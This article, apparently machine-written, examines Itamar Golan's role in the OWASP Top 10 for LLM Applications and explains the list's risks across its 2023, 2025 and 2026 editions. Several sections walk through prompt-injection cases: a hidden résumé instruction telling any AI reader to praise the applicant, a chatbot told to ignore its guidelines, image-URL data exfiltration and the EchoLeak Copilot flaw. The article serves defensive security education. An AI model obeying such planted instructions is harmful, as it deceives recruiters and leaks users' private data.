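# Itamar Golan, Prompt Security and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

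## Golan's part in writing the first list

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the ten most serious security risks in software that relies on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Volunteers write it under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). They published the first edition in August 2023, a second, called the 2025 edition, in November 2024, and a third in August 2026. Itamar Golan, co-founder and chief executive of the Israeli company Prompt Security, was on the core team for the first edition. It is harder to establish how much of the text he wrote, because OWASP credits people for the document as a whole and the fullest description of his contribution comes from his own company.

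### OWASP, LLM applications and agents

OWASP describes itself as a nonprofit foundation that improves software security through open-source projects, communities and education, and everything it publishes is free. Its Top 10 lists began with web applications. Steve Wilson, who started the LLM list, recounts their history in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP, wrote the first Top 10 in 2001, when the web was a few years old and most developers knew little about securing web applications. He wanted a short, accessible account of the worst risks. Developers in 2023 knew similarly little about securing LLMs.

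An LLM takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. The developer of an email assistant, for example, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions ("summarise the user's new messages in three lines") that the user normally never sees. The application sends the system prompt and the day's emails to the model as one text, and only displays the reply. If the developer also connects the application to a tool that sends mail, and uses the model's output to determine when to send it, the assistant becomes an agent, which is an LLM application that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. In draft 0.9 of the list, OWASP (2023) noted that an LLM has no inherent agency and that applications often use its output to trigger actions. The list therefore concerns applications more than models.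 An email that contains hidden instructions (an instance of prompt injection, the first risk on the list) does far more damage when the assistant can send mail than when it can only summarise.

### Golan before August 2023

Golan came to the subject from data science. In *“Hello, World!” We’re Prompt Security, the Singular Platform for GenAI Security*, a post introducing the company, Golan (2024) described a thesis on transformers, the neural-network design behind today's LLMs, and dated his interest in them to 2017. He served in the Israeli military, worked as a data scientist at the security company Check Point, and then joined Orca Security, a cloud security company, where he met Lior Drihem. Prompt Security (2024) credits Drihem with more than 25 years of work on security products and more than 25 patents.

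At Orca, Golan and Drihem used OpenAI's GPT models to build a feature that wrote out the steps for fixing each weakness Orca's product flagged in a customer's systems. Golan recalls that the project also made clear to them that any application with GPT-like abilities would be open to a new range of attacks. They talked to dozens of AI and security practitioners to check that the worry was real, and founded Prompt Security in August 2023, with Golan as chief executive and Drihem as chief technology officer. Its software inspects the text that goes into and comes out of generative AI tools. The company stayed out of public view until 24 January 2024.

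All of this comes from Golan himself. Interviews repeat it but add little independent support. In Pulse 2.0's *Prompt Security*, his answer about his background matches the company post nearly word for word. Still, there is no obvious reason to doubt the outline, and OWASP's documents independently show that both founders were in the LLM project by mid-2023.

### From a weekend draft to version 1.0

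Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, began alone in the spring of 2023. He found plenty of research on the security of AI in general but little organised work on LLMs. He collected the existing papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list and asked it for a Top 10 for LLMs in the same format. He sent the result to Williams, who was also Contrast Security's chief technology officer, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, this version 0.1 took Wilson one weekend, and the OWASP Foundation approved the project in May. The project's public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, dates from 16 May 2023.

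From then on, the list was group work, as version 1.1 describes (OWASP, 2023). The volunteers brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and cut these to ten through several rounds of voting. A separate sub-team then worked on each remaining entry's examples, attack scenarios and prevention advice, and put the entry out for public review.

The first public version was draft 0.5, dated 1 July 2023. OWASP (2023) presented it as a preview and promised another month of work. It already had ten ranked entries, so much of the proposing and at least some of the voting must have happened in the six weeks or so after the repository opened. The draft was rough in places (one list of precautions still had "Prevention Step 2" before an item), but the US Department of Health and Human Services referred to it in an advisory that July, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

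Over the following month, the volunteers changed the lower half of the list more than the upper half. The first five risks kept their order. The volunteers dropped an entry on permissions between plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other services) and moved the entry on insecure plugins from tenth place to seventh. "Data Leakage" became "Sensitive Information Disclosure" and rose from seventh to sixth. Model theft was added at number ten. John Sotiropoulos, a core team member from the software company Kainos, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team judged each risk by its sophistication and by its relevance to how people use LLMs. Prompt injection came first because developers face it with any model and any use, while insecure plugins matter only to people who use plugins.

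OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August, and a revision followed on 16 October. Ads Dawson, then at the AI company Cohere, led the revision, and the volunteers dealt with 35 suggestions from the community, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023). They updated examples, tightened definitions and added a diagram showing where each risk arises in a typical application.

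Accounts differ on how many people took part. OWASP counted over 370 members in draft 0.5, of whom more than 100 were actively contributing. Just after the release of version 1.0, Infosecurity Magazine reported 15 core members, over 100 active contributors and over 400 community members. By October, OWASP counted nearly 500 experts and over 125 active contributors. Wilson later remembered "a couple hundred people" on the podcast *Curiouser & Curiouser*. Much of the difference is probably because the group was still growing and the sources had different ideas of who counted as a participant. A core team of 15 would be about one in eight of the active contributors in OWASP's October figures. OWASP counted 43 proposed threats, while the magazine reported "over 45".

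### What OWASP's records show

The best evidence for Golan's role is a page that OWASP now marks as legacy. It lists Golan among the 15 people who "played especially key roles in the creation of the version 1.0" and whom the project chose to help govern it. Wilson is "Overall Lead", Mike Finch is "Design Lead", and the other 13 all have the title "Expert". OWASP does not single out Golan or describe what any of the experts did.

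That page is good evidence of who was on the team, but the affiliations it lists date from later. For example, it places Dawson at a company called Dreadnode, although OWASP's announcement of version 1.1 listed him at Cohere in October 2023. The "Prompt Security" next to Golan's name therefore doesn't show that the company took part in the drafting.

Draft 0.5 ends with a page of names and a note that core members appear in blue. In the PDF's text layer (what a reader gets by copying the text out), Golan's name is in a group of 14 names separate from the main alphabetical list. Thirteen of those 14 people are also on the legacy core team page, so the group almost certainly corresponds to the names in blue. Drihem's name is in the main list, among the ordinary contributors. Draft 0.9 has the same arrangement. This puts Golan on the core team by 1 July 2023, and Drihem was contributing by then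 too.

Most people on these pages have an employer beside their names. Golan and Drihem apparently have none, and neither Orca Security nor Prompt Security is among the companies listed. Prompt Security did not yet exist in July. It was about two months old when version 1.1 came out in October, but the credits still name both founders without it. The simplest explanation is that they had not yet announced the company. Other firms were quicker to advertise their connection. When version 1.0 came out, HackerOne, which organises security testing by outside hackers, publicised the work of its two core team members, Finch and Manjesh S.

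There is much less evidence about which entries Golan worked on. The entries in the drafts have no bylines. In its September 2023 newsletter, OWASP (2023) named seven people who had particular jobs on the project, such as Dawson for the revision and Jason Ross for style, but Golan is not among them. It also thanked the "vulnerability entry leads" without naming them. The project's list of open issues on GitHub from May 2024, where OWASP collected corrections and suggestions, has none under Golan's name, though one from that March is a request to update Prompt's logo. A list from that date would miss most of the previous summer's work. OWASP directed volunteers to a wiki and to channels on Slack, a messaging service, and chat seldom leaves a public record of who proposed which sentence. Golan may have written much of one entry or a little of several, but none of these documents credits him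 with a particular one.

### What the company says

In its first public statement on the matter, a press release of January 2024, Prompt Security wrote that Golan was on the core team and that Drihem "contributed to the project". Both statements match the credits in OWASP's drafts.

Later descriptions give Golan a larger role. Prompt Security's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2024), a post on the company's blog, credits Golan with "a significant role in the list's compilation". It is also the only source with any detail about the work. According to the post, Golan "assessed and refined language on various vulnerabilities" with other contributors, then helped decide which wording should go forward. This is believable because it fits the rounds of voting and the sub-teams that OWASP describes, but it could describe nearly anyone on the project.

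Such editing could be substantial. For example, in draft 0.5 the volunteers defined insecure output handling, in which an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, as a type of prompt injection. By version 1.1 they had redefined it as a failure to check the output, whatever made the output bad, and had added a paragraph to separate it from overreliance on what models produce. A developer who read the first definition might have tried to fix the problem by filtering what users type, while the second points to the place where the output enters the next system. There is no evidence that Golan worked on this change.

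The blog post describes Golan's work under a heading about "Prompt Security's Vital Role", but the dates make a vital role for the company in producing the 2023 list close to impossible, even if its two founders played a considerable one. OWASP (2024) dates the project's start to May 2023, its first release to August and its update to October. Prompt Security gives its own founding as August 2023, without a day. The brainstorming, the 43 write-ups and both preliminary drafts came before August, and version 1.0 came out on August 1. The company could therefore have existed for the October revision, but for hardly any of the earlier work.

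The wording of Golan's own statement also varies. The company's blog quotes him as saying "I am proud to have supported this project from the beginning", but OWASP's version opens with "We're proud". The singular is easier to defend, because Golan was on the core team within about six weeks of the repository's opening. His claim holds for the collaborative project, though not for the weekend when Wilson wrote version 0.1 alone.

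In the January 2024 post, Golan wrote that "we've also been involved from the beginning" in the list. If "we" means him and his co-founder Drihem, the credits in draft 0.5 support the claim. The passage is about the period when the two were working out the idea for their business, so Golan was helping to rank the risks of LLM applications while considering a company that would sell protection against them. This was not unusual in the group, which had many members from security companies, and the voting limited how much any one member could affect the ranking. In a later interview, Okta's *Founders in Focus Itamar Golan of Prompt Security*, he said "we played a key role in compiling" the list, without making clear whether "we" meant the two founders or the company.

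### Golan and the later editions

The blog post adds that Golan "continues to contribute" to new OWASP guidance. OWASP's lists of leaders don't support this. In September 2024, while volunteers were preparing what became the 2025 list, OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) named leads for nearly every existing entry and for four candidate entries. Golan was not among them, though Wilson, Dawson and Ken Huang, all from the 2023 core team, were.

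Golan is also missing from the project's more recent pages. As of December 2026, OWASP's *Core Team Member* page lists eight people but not him. It also omits Wilson, whom OWASP (2025) identified as co-chair when it renamed the wider effort the GenAI Security Project, so absence from that page is weak evidence that someone has left. Nor is Golan among the seven workstream leads OWASP names for the Top 10. On the web page for the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" and names nobody. Golan may well have commented on drafts or voted on entries, neither of which requires a leadership role. His biographies still cite a core team position (SC Media's *Itamar Golan* calls him a "core contributor"), but OWASP's records tie that position to the work of 2023.

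## Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure

Prompt injection ranks first and sensitive information disclosure second in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. The two are closely connected because an attacker who can slip instructions to a model can often use them to extract private data from the surrounding application.

### Why prompt injection is possible

OWASP has broadened its definition of prompt injection. In 2023, it described an attacker who uses crafted input to make a model carry out the attacker's intentions. For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) removed the attacker and defined prompt injection as any case where a prompt changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even by accident. In one of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses an LLM to polish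 a résumé and triggers the detection. The 2026 definition is similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers input from a legitimate user or an attacker that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend.

Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives the system prompt, the user's question, the earlier conversation and any web page the application has fetched as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a form that asked for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers dealt with this through parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database doesn't run the data as a command. OWASP says in the 2026 entry that LLMs have no clean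 equivalent, according to Respan, a company that sells security testing for AI agents. In a 2026 talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because no reliable mechanism gives the system prompt more authority than a user's query or a retrieved document.

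The 2025 edition instead attributes the problem to the "stochastic influence" in how models work, meaning the randomness in their output. This explanation is weaker because a model that always gave the same reply to the same text would still receive instructions and data in one stream, and attacks on it would be easier to test.

In a direct injection, the user (or someone with the user's access) supplies the input. For example, an attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private records and send emails. OWASP used "jailbreaking" as another name for this in 2023, but has since narrowed the term to attempts to make a model disregard its safety rules.

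In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in material, such as a website or a file, that the user did not write or see. The victim is usually the user, who may only have asked for a summary. Many applications now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. An attacker who can edit one of those documents can affect anyone whose question causes the software to retrieve it.

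The 2026 edition also covers instructions in images and audio, tool results, and an application's long-term memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that an injection stored in memory affects every later session that reads it.

### The résumé example

OWASP illustrated indirect injection with a job application in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. An applicant's résumé might include a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to call the applicant an excellent candidate. The sentence could be white text on a white page, because an injection doesn't have to be visible to people as long as the model receives it.

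A recruiter opens the résumé in the company's LLM application and asks it to summarise the document and say whether the applicant is a good candidate. The application extracts the text without its colour, so white letters become indistinguishable from black ones, and joins it to the system prompt and the recruiter's question. The model then has one request from the recruiter and another from the applicant, and nothing in the input's structure shows which has authority. If the model follows the applicant's hidden instruction, it recommends the candidate regardless of what the rest of the résumé contains, and the recruiter sees an ordinary document and a favourable summary.

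The applicant was entitled to send a résumé and the recruiter was entitled to read it, so nobody broke into anything. OWASP's 2023 text calls the model a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

In the 2025 version, the applicant splits the instruction across different parts of the résumé. Each piece looks harmless, and the instruction takes effect only when the model reads the pieces together. A filter that looks for one suspicious sentence would probably miss it.

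Akdemir and Levy (2025), of the job site Indeed, presented what they believed was the most extensive investigation of prompt injection in résumé analysis. In one of their examples, software sorts the contents of a résumé into categories, and an attack can alter several categories at once. This could be harder to notice than a glowing summary, since a recruiter who searches a database by category may never open the original résumé.

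### What the mitigations limit

In 2023, OWASP wrote that there is "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM". The 2025 edition is less definite, saying it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". The 2026 edition repeats the warning more bluntly in a passage that Invicti quotes: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It advises developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Wilson gave similar advice when OWASP (2026) announced the edition, calling for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

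Under least privilege, the developer therefore gives the application only the access its task requires. A résumé summariser has to read one file, but it doesn't need to read other applicants' files or send email. If its credentials permit neither, a hidden instruction to do either will fail. In the 2025 edition, OWASP also advises developers to handle such functions in ordinary code rather than give them to the model. However, least privilege can't remove access that the task needs, such as an email assistant's access to email. It also can't prevent the false recommendation, because the résumé tool has to be able to write summaries.

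Human approval limits what the application can do without the user's knowledge. OWASP's example is an assistant that must ask before it sends or deletes an email. Approval should work well when the action is obviously wrong, since someone who asked for a summary of a web page will presumably notice a request to delete their inbox. It works much less well when the user relies on the model for the facts. OWASP warned in 2023 that a compromised model may hide or change information before the user sees it. In the résumé example, a human already makes the decision, and the attack misleads that human.

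Developers can also mark untrusted content. In 2023, OWASP suggested ChatML, an OpenAI format that labels each part of the input with its source. The labels may make the model less likely to follow an instruction inside a résumé, but they reach the model in the same sequence as the text they describe, and nothing forces the model to act on them. OWASP's 2025 edition recommends instructing the model to ignore attempts to modify its core instructions, and Prompt Security repeats this advice in its summary of the list. This measure has the same weakness, because nothing forces the model to follow the added instruction.

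Treating the model as an untrusted user means checking its output as carefully as a stranger's input. If the model produces a command to delete a database table, the application should verify that the person using it has the right to delete tables. For sensitive actions, the 2026 edition recommends fixed rules in code that recheck each call when it runs, according to Respan. Such rules can stop a forbidden command, but they can't detect a false statement in an acceptable format, such as a résumé tool wrongly calling an applicant an "excellent candidate". OWASP's 2023 suggestion to visually highlight responses that may be untrustworthy would help the recruiter more, provided the application can identify them.

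The 2025 edition adds input and output filters, checks on the format of replies, and regular simulated attacks. These make attacks harder or help developers find weaknesses first. Least privilege is probably the most dependable of the measures above, since it still restricts the model's access after the model has followed the wrong instruction.

### How private data gets out

OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers the risk that a model's output exposes sensitive information, such as personal details, health and financial records, passwords, legal documents and confidential business data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 edition refers more broadly to exposure through an unauthorised channel.

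The change matters because data can leak through more than the reply on the screen. According to Respan, the 2026 entry also covers logs, the model's reasoning traces and the details that a model passes to a tool. An assistant might refuse to tell a user someone's account number, yet include the number in a search request to an outside service. If an application stores recent results to save time, an unusually fast reply may also reveal that somebody else has just asked the same question.

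A model can memorise passages from its training data and later reveal them to users. OWASP advises developers to remove or mask sensitive content before training and to let users opt out of having their data included. It also suggests adding statistical noise, which makes individual records harder to reconstruct, and training on data that stays on separate servers, which avoids collecting it all in one place. Developers have to do nearly all of this in advance. SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* points out that there is no guaranteed way to stop a model from revealing sensitive information once it has memorised it.

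Other leaks come from data that the application gives the model while it is running, such as uploaded files, database records or passages found through RAG. For example, if a company assistant can search all personnel files, an intern could ask about pay and receive a summary of the salary list. The developer could tell the model in the system prompt not to discuss salaries, but OWASP cautions that a model may not follow such restrictions and that prompt injection can bypass them. Checking the intern's permissions before the search is much safer, because the model can't reveal a file it never received. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists this check among the edition's recommendations as "Authorize Before Retrieval".

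Checking permissions doesn't help when the user is allowed to see the data but the application also sends it somewhere else. According to Respan, the 2026 edition recommends addressing this by applying the same classification and redaction rules to every channel as to the final reply. Pattern matching can find and remove text with a regular form, such as a card number, but is less likely to recognise an unannounced merger described in ordinary prose.

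Finally, users type sensitive information into outside services themselves. OWASP warns that people may do this unintentionally and that a model may later disclose the data in its output. The remedies in the entry are mostly user training, clear policies on how long a service keeps data, and a way for users to opt out of having their data used to train models. These depend on users being careful and providers keeping their promises. OWASP also lists technical measures that could help, including redacting text before the model processes it and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. But it doesn't explain how an employer might apply them to a service that another company runs.

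### OWASP's definition and Prompt Security's

Prompt Security's summary of the 2025 list divides sensitive information disclosure into two kinds and gives them equal weight. "LLM integration" covers applications that reveal data through their outputs, and "LLM usage" covers users who enter sensitive data into external LLM applications.

OWASP's text partly supports this. The 2025 entry mentions users who provide sensitive data by mistake. Its first two references are articles about Samsung's leak through ChatGPT and a tool that stops company secrets from being fed to ChatGPT, so the contributors clearly had employees' behaviour in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2026 edition goes further and describes accidental input by users as the typical way the problem begins.

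OWASP and Prompt Security differ on when disclosure happens. If an employee pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot, Prompt Security's definition already counts that as disclosure. Under OWASP's 2025 definition, the employee has created a risk, and disclosure happens if the model later reveals the contract to someone else. The 2026 wording narrows the difference slightly, since an unapproved chatbot could count as an unauthorised channel. But the definition still concerns a system that exposes data, and the magazine's account still describes two steps, in which users enter the data and the system later exposes it.

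The rest of the 2025 entry also mostly concerns applications. In its three attack scenarios, a user receives another user's personal data, an attacker gets past input filters, and a developer carelessly includes sensitive data in training. None of the scenarios simply involves an employee using an outside chatbot.

The company's broader definition is reasonable for an employer concerned about confidentiality, because the employer loses control of the contract as soon as it reaches another company's servers, whether or not a model ever repeats it. The definition also suits Prompt Security's business, which sells software that inspects what employees send to AI tools. But as a summary of OWASP's entry, it gives too much weight to what employees disclose. The two controls that Prompt Security lists under this risk, restricting access to external data sources and keeping user data out of training,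 are mainly for whoever builds or runs the application, and neither would stop the employee from pasting the contract.

### When the two risks combine

In 2023, OWASP described an attack that combines the two risks. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and a user asks an LLM application to summarise the page. The instruction makes the model add an image whose web address contains a summary of the user's conversation. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that summary to the attacker's server, without the user having to click on anything.

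EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, showed that a widely used product could be open to this kind of attack. Copilot can draw on a user's work email and documents. The attack began with an email containing hidden instructions, and the user then only had to ask Copilot a routine question. Copilot could read the attacker's email along with the private material it needed for an answer, and the instructions could direct it to send some of that material out.

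Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) as proof that attackers are actively targeting AI systems in use. A CVE number shows that a security flaw has been catalogued, but not that attackers have used it. Researchers often report flaws to companies before any criminal has used them, so EchoLeak is better evidence that the attack was possible than that anyone lost data to it.

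Least privilege would have been difficult to apply here, because reading email and documents is much of what people want from Copilot. Asking the user to approve each search would have been tedious and would not have revealed the instruction hidden in the email. Restricting where the output can go is more practical, for instance by refusing to load images from unfamiliar addresses. The 2026 edition now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's reply, but Invicti notes that OWASP put this under a different risk, improper output handling.

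## The other risks and how the ranking changed

Improper output handling, which covers software fetching whatever a model's reply names, fell from second in the 2023 edition to tenth in the 2026 edition. Only prompt injection has kept the same rank in all three editions. The table tracks each risk across editions, using Respan's mapping of older entries to newer ones.

| 2026 edition | 2025 edition | 2023 edition |
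|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 6. Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6. Excessive agency | 8. Excessive agency |
| 4. Supply chain | 3. Supply chain | 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4. Data and model poisoning | 3. Training data poisoning |
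| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10. Unbounded consumption | 4. Model denial of service |
| 7. Misinformation | 9. Misinformation | 9. Overreliance |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7. System prompt leakage | No entry |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | No entry |
| 10. Improper output handling | 5. Improper output handling | 2. Insecure output handling |
| Part of 6 | Part of 10 | 10. Model theft |
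| Split between 3 and 4 | Split between 6 and 3 | 7. Insecure plugin design |

OWASP also gives each entry a code based on its rank. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so a security report that cites a code without a year is ambiguous. DeepStrike (2026) found that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, which probably added to the confusion.

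### The eight other risks

An application has excessive agency when it can do more than its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. The vulnerability comes from tools with unneeded functions, overly broad permissions, and freedom to act without approval.

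Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. A script in a chatbot's reply can then run in the user's browser. The 2026 entry also covers insecure code from AI coding assistants.

Misinformation is wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Invicti describes a hypothetical assistant that reviews code and files a critical ticket about a vulnerability that doesn't exist. An engineer then spends three hours looking for it.

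Unbounded consumption means an application allows excessive, uncontrolled use of its model. An attacker can take the service down, run up the owner's bill, or collect enough answers to build a copy of the model. OWASP now emphasises that a request can cost an attacker almost nothing and still be expensive to answer. Agents make this worse, because one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company. Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much in that case, so the 2026 entry also calls for spending caps and automatic cut-offs.

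Supply chain risks come from the parts of an application that someone else made, such as training data, a base model, or an adapter (a small file that adjusts how a model behaves). The 2026 edition adds the risk that a downloaded model isn't what it's labeled as. A model's documentation describes its origin but doesn't prove it, so developers also need digital signatures and file checks.

In data and model poisoning, someone corrupts a model or its data to change how the model behaves. A poisoned model can pass ordinary tests because it may behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The 2026 entry also covers attackers who remove a model's safety behaviour through fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a purpose.

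Vector and embedding weaknesses affect software that searches by meaning, as RAG systems usually do. The software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker may be able to reconstruct a passage from its embedding. If several customers share a database, a search may also return one customer's documents to another.

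Hidden context exposure happens when an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs material that the application gives the model but doesn't show the user. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* lists the system prompt, retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can call as examples of this material. According to Invicti, OWASP treats the exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks worse. An attacker who knows which tools an assistant has can write a better injection. If the hidden text contains a password, exposing it is already a leak, even without another attack.

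### The changes in the 2025 edition

OWASP replaced two entries from 2023, model theft and insecure plugin design, with vector and embedding weaknesses and system prompt leakage. It merged model theft into unbounded consumption, since copying a model usually takes many queries. It split insecure plugin design between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from.

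Most of the new names reflected a change in scope. "Overreliance", a mistake by users, became "misinformation", a fault in the output. Model denial of service became unbounded consumption to include costs as well as outages, and fell from fourth to tenth. Training data poisoning became data and model poisoning because attackers can also poison a model after training.

Sensitive information disclosure rose four places, from sixth to second. The vote alone decided the order of that edition, so the rise shows that practitioners had become more worried about leaks, but not that leaks had become more common. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, Wilson said that the 2025 list captured what practitioners were seeing as generative AI moved rapidly into companies. That rapid adoption is probably the main reason for the rise. A company that connects a model to its contracts and customer records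 has far more to lose than one whose chatbot can't reach private files.

### The changes in the 2026 edition

OWASP added no categories in 2026 and put new kinds of attack into existing entries. According to Respan, OWASP did this because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list without improving it.

Eight of the ten entries moved. Unbounded consumption rose four places, excessive agency three and misinformation two. Improper output handling fell five places, and the other four that moved fell one place each. Invicti incorrectly calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

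Improper output handling fell a long way in the ranking, but developers haven't necessarily solved the problem. OWASP widened the entry in the same edition, and Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent.

Excessive agency rose because practitioners voted it higher and incident records also supported a higher rank. Both probably reflect the spread of agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began. By 2026 many could retain information from earlier sessions, open files and carry out multi-step tasks, which makes an unneeded permission much more dangerous.

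Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagreed with the ranking. He argued that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it for safety could leave it less secure. This is a reasonable warning about crude restrictions, but it does little to show that third place is too high. An agent that repairs code may need broad access to the code, but it doesn't need permission to delete customer records, which is the kind of permission OWASP's entry is about.

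Excessive agency rose in this edition, which is slightly odd because OWASP had published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list now covers the model as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers the model as an actor with tools and memory. Excessive agency is on the border between the two, and OWASP advises reading both.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

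Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first made the list, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the order. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of these (about 86%) as detailed enough to use. The community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

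The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The data's quarter of the weight is still enough to move an entry noticeably when the data and the vote differ widely. The two agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, the entry whose rank OWASP is most confident about.

The rankings by vote and by incident count differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The project leaders call this a "defense effect".

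OWASP presumably combined scores of some kind, and prompt injection led the vote by enough to stay first despite ranking low in the incident data. A weighted average of ranks would almost certainly have put sensitive information disclosure first. With a quarter of the weight on the incident data, prompt injection would have averaged at least 3.5, because it ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents. Sensitive information disclosure ranked near the top in both and would have averaged closer to 2.

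The defence effect is plausible, but a low count doesn't establish it. The count would also be low if attackers had found easier methods, or if companies seldom noticed or reported injections. Classification could also lower the count. EchoLeak, for example, combined prompt injection with data disclosure, and a classifier that had to pick one category could defensibly have chosen disclosure. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean "the defenses are working", unless those defences are mostly outside the model.

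A better reason to keep prompt injection first is that it can lead to many of the other risks. Someone who controls a model's instructions can try to make it leak data, misuse its tools or run up costs. Counting each incident once, under its final effect, would miss the role of prompt injection in causing it.

Misinformation had the opposite pattern and the widest gap of any entry. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records, and it finished seventh. Mend.io, which sells software for securing code, suggests that security practitioners think first of attackers, while many misinformation incidents have no attacker. The choice of sources may also have contributed, since a database of AI harms is likely to contain many cases of chatbots giving people false information, while a vulnerability database will mostly contain flaws that someone can fix in a particular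 product.

OWASP took the low incident count for prompt injection as a sign that the records understate the risk, and the high count for misinformation as a sign that voters underestimated that risk. Both readings may be right, but the incident data were a less independent check on the vote than the phrase "real-world incidents" might suggest.

### Rich Harang's objections

Rich Harang, who was on the 2023 core team with Golan, chose not to work on the 2025 edition and reviewed it soon after it came out. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Harang (2025) called the list's existence "a net good" and approved of the entries on prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. His main complaint was that in several other entries the title, the threat and the recommended defences didn't match. Some of the 2026 changes go in the direction he wanted, but there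 is no sign that OWASP made them in response to him.

The clearest case is system prompt leakage. Harang thought the name was misleading because the real danger is that developers rely on the prompt staying secret. He wanted OWASP's fourth recommendation, to keep all security controls outside the model, to come first. In 2026 OWASP changed the name and told developers to assume that users can discover any hidden context. It also made controls outside the model the edition's main advice. But the new name still refers to the exposure, which Harang considered the lesser problem.

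He also objected that the unbounded consumption entry started with overloaded services and large bills, then turned to model theft. Some of its defences, such as watermarking a model's output, had little to do with limiting use. The 2026 entry puts more emphasis on cost, and spending caps address consumption directly. But OWASP kept model theft in the entry, so part of the mismatch remains.

OWASP did less about the overlap between the data and model poisoning entry and the supply chain entry. Harang found the two poorly separated, and in 2026 both still cover corrupted training data. He thought the most serious omission in the poisoning entry was access control, since cleaning a dataset achieves little if an attacker can contaminate it again. Respan's summary of the 2026 entry doesn't mention access control for training data either, though it contains little about defences of any kind.

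His criticism of the sensitive information disclosure entry was more technical. The entry mixed leaks of training data with leaks of what users had typed, and recommended some defences designed for other threats. Homomorphic encryption, for example, protects a user's queries from whoever runs the model, but doesn't stop a user from extracting data by asking the model questions. The 2026 definition covers disclosure through any unauthorised channel, which at least gives the different leaks something in common but also widens an already broad entry.

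Harang would have divided vector and embedding weaknesses among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain, but OWASP kept the entry and its name. Respan reports a reasonable argument for keeping it, which is that many of these attacks exploit the similarity search itself and work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. This justifies a separate entry for reconstructing text from embeddings, but it is less convincing for a search that returns another customer's documents, because that is a failure to check permissions. OWASP also kept the name "excessive agency", which Harang wanted to replace with "Failure to Implement Least Privilege". The difference is mostly in wording, since OWASP already told developers in 2025 to check permissions in the systems that receive a model's requests rather than let the model decide what it may do.

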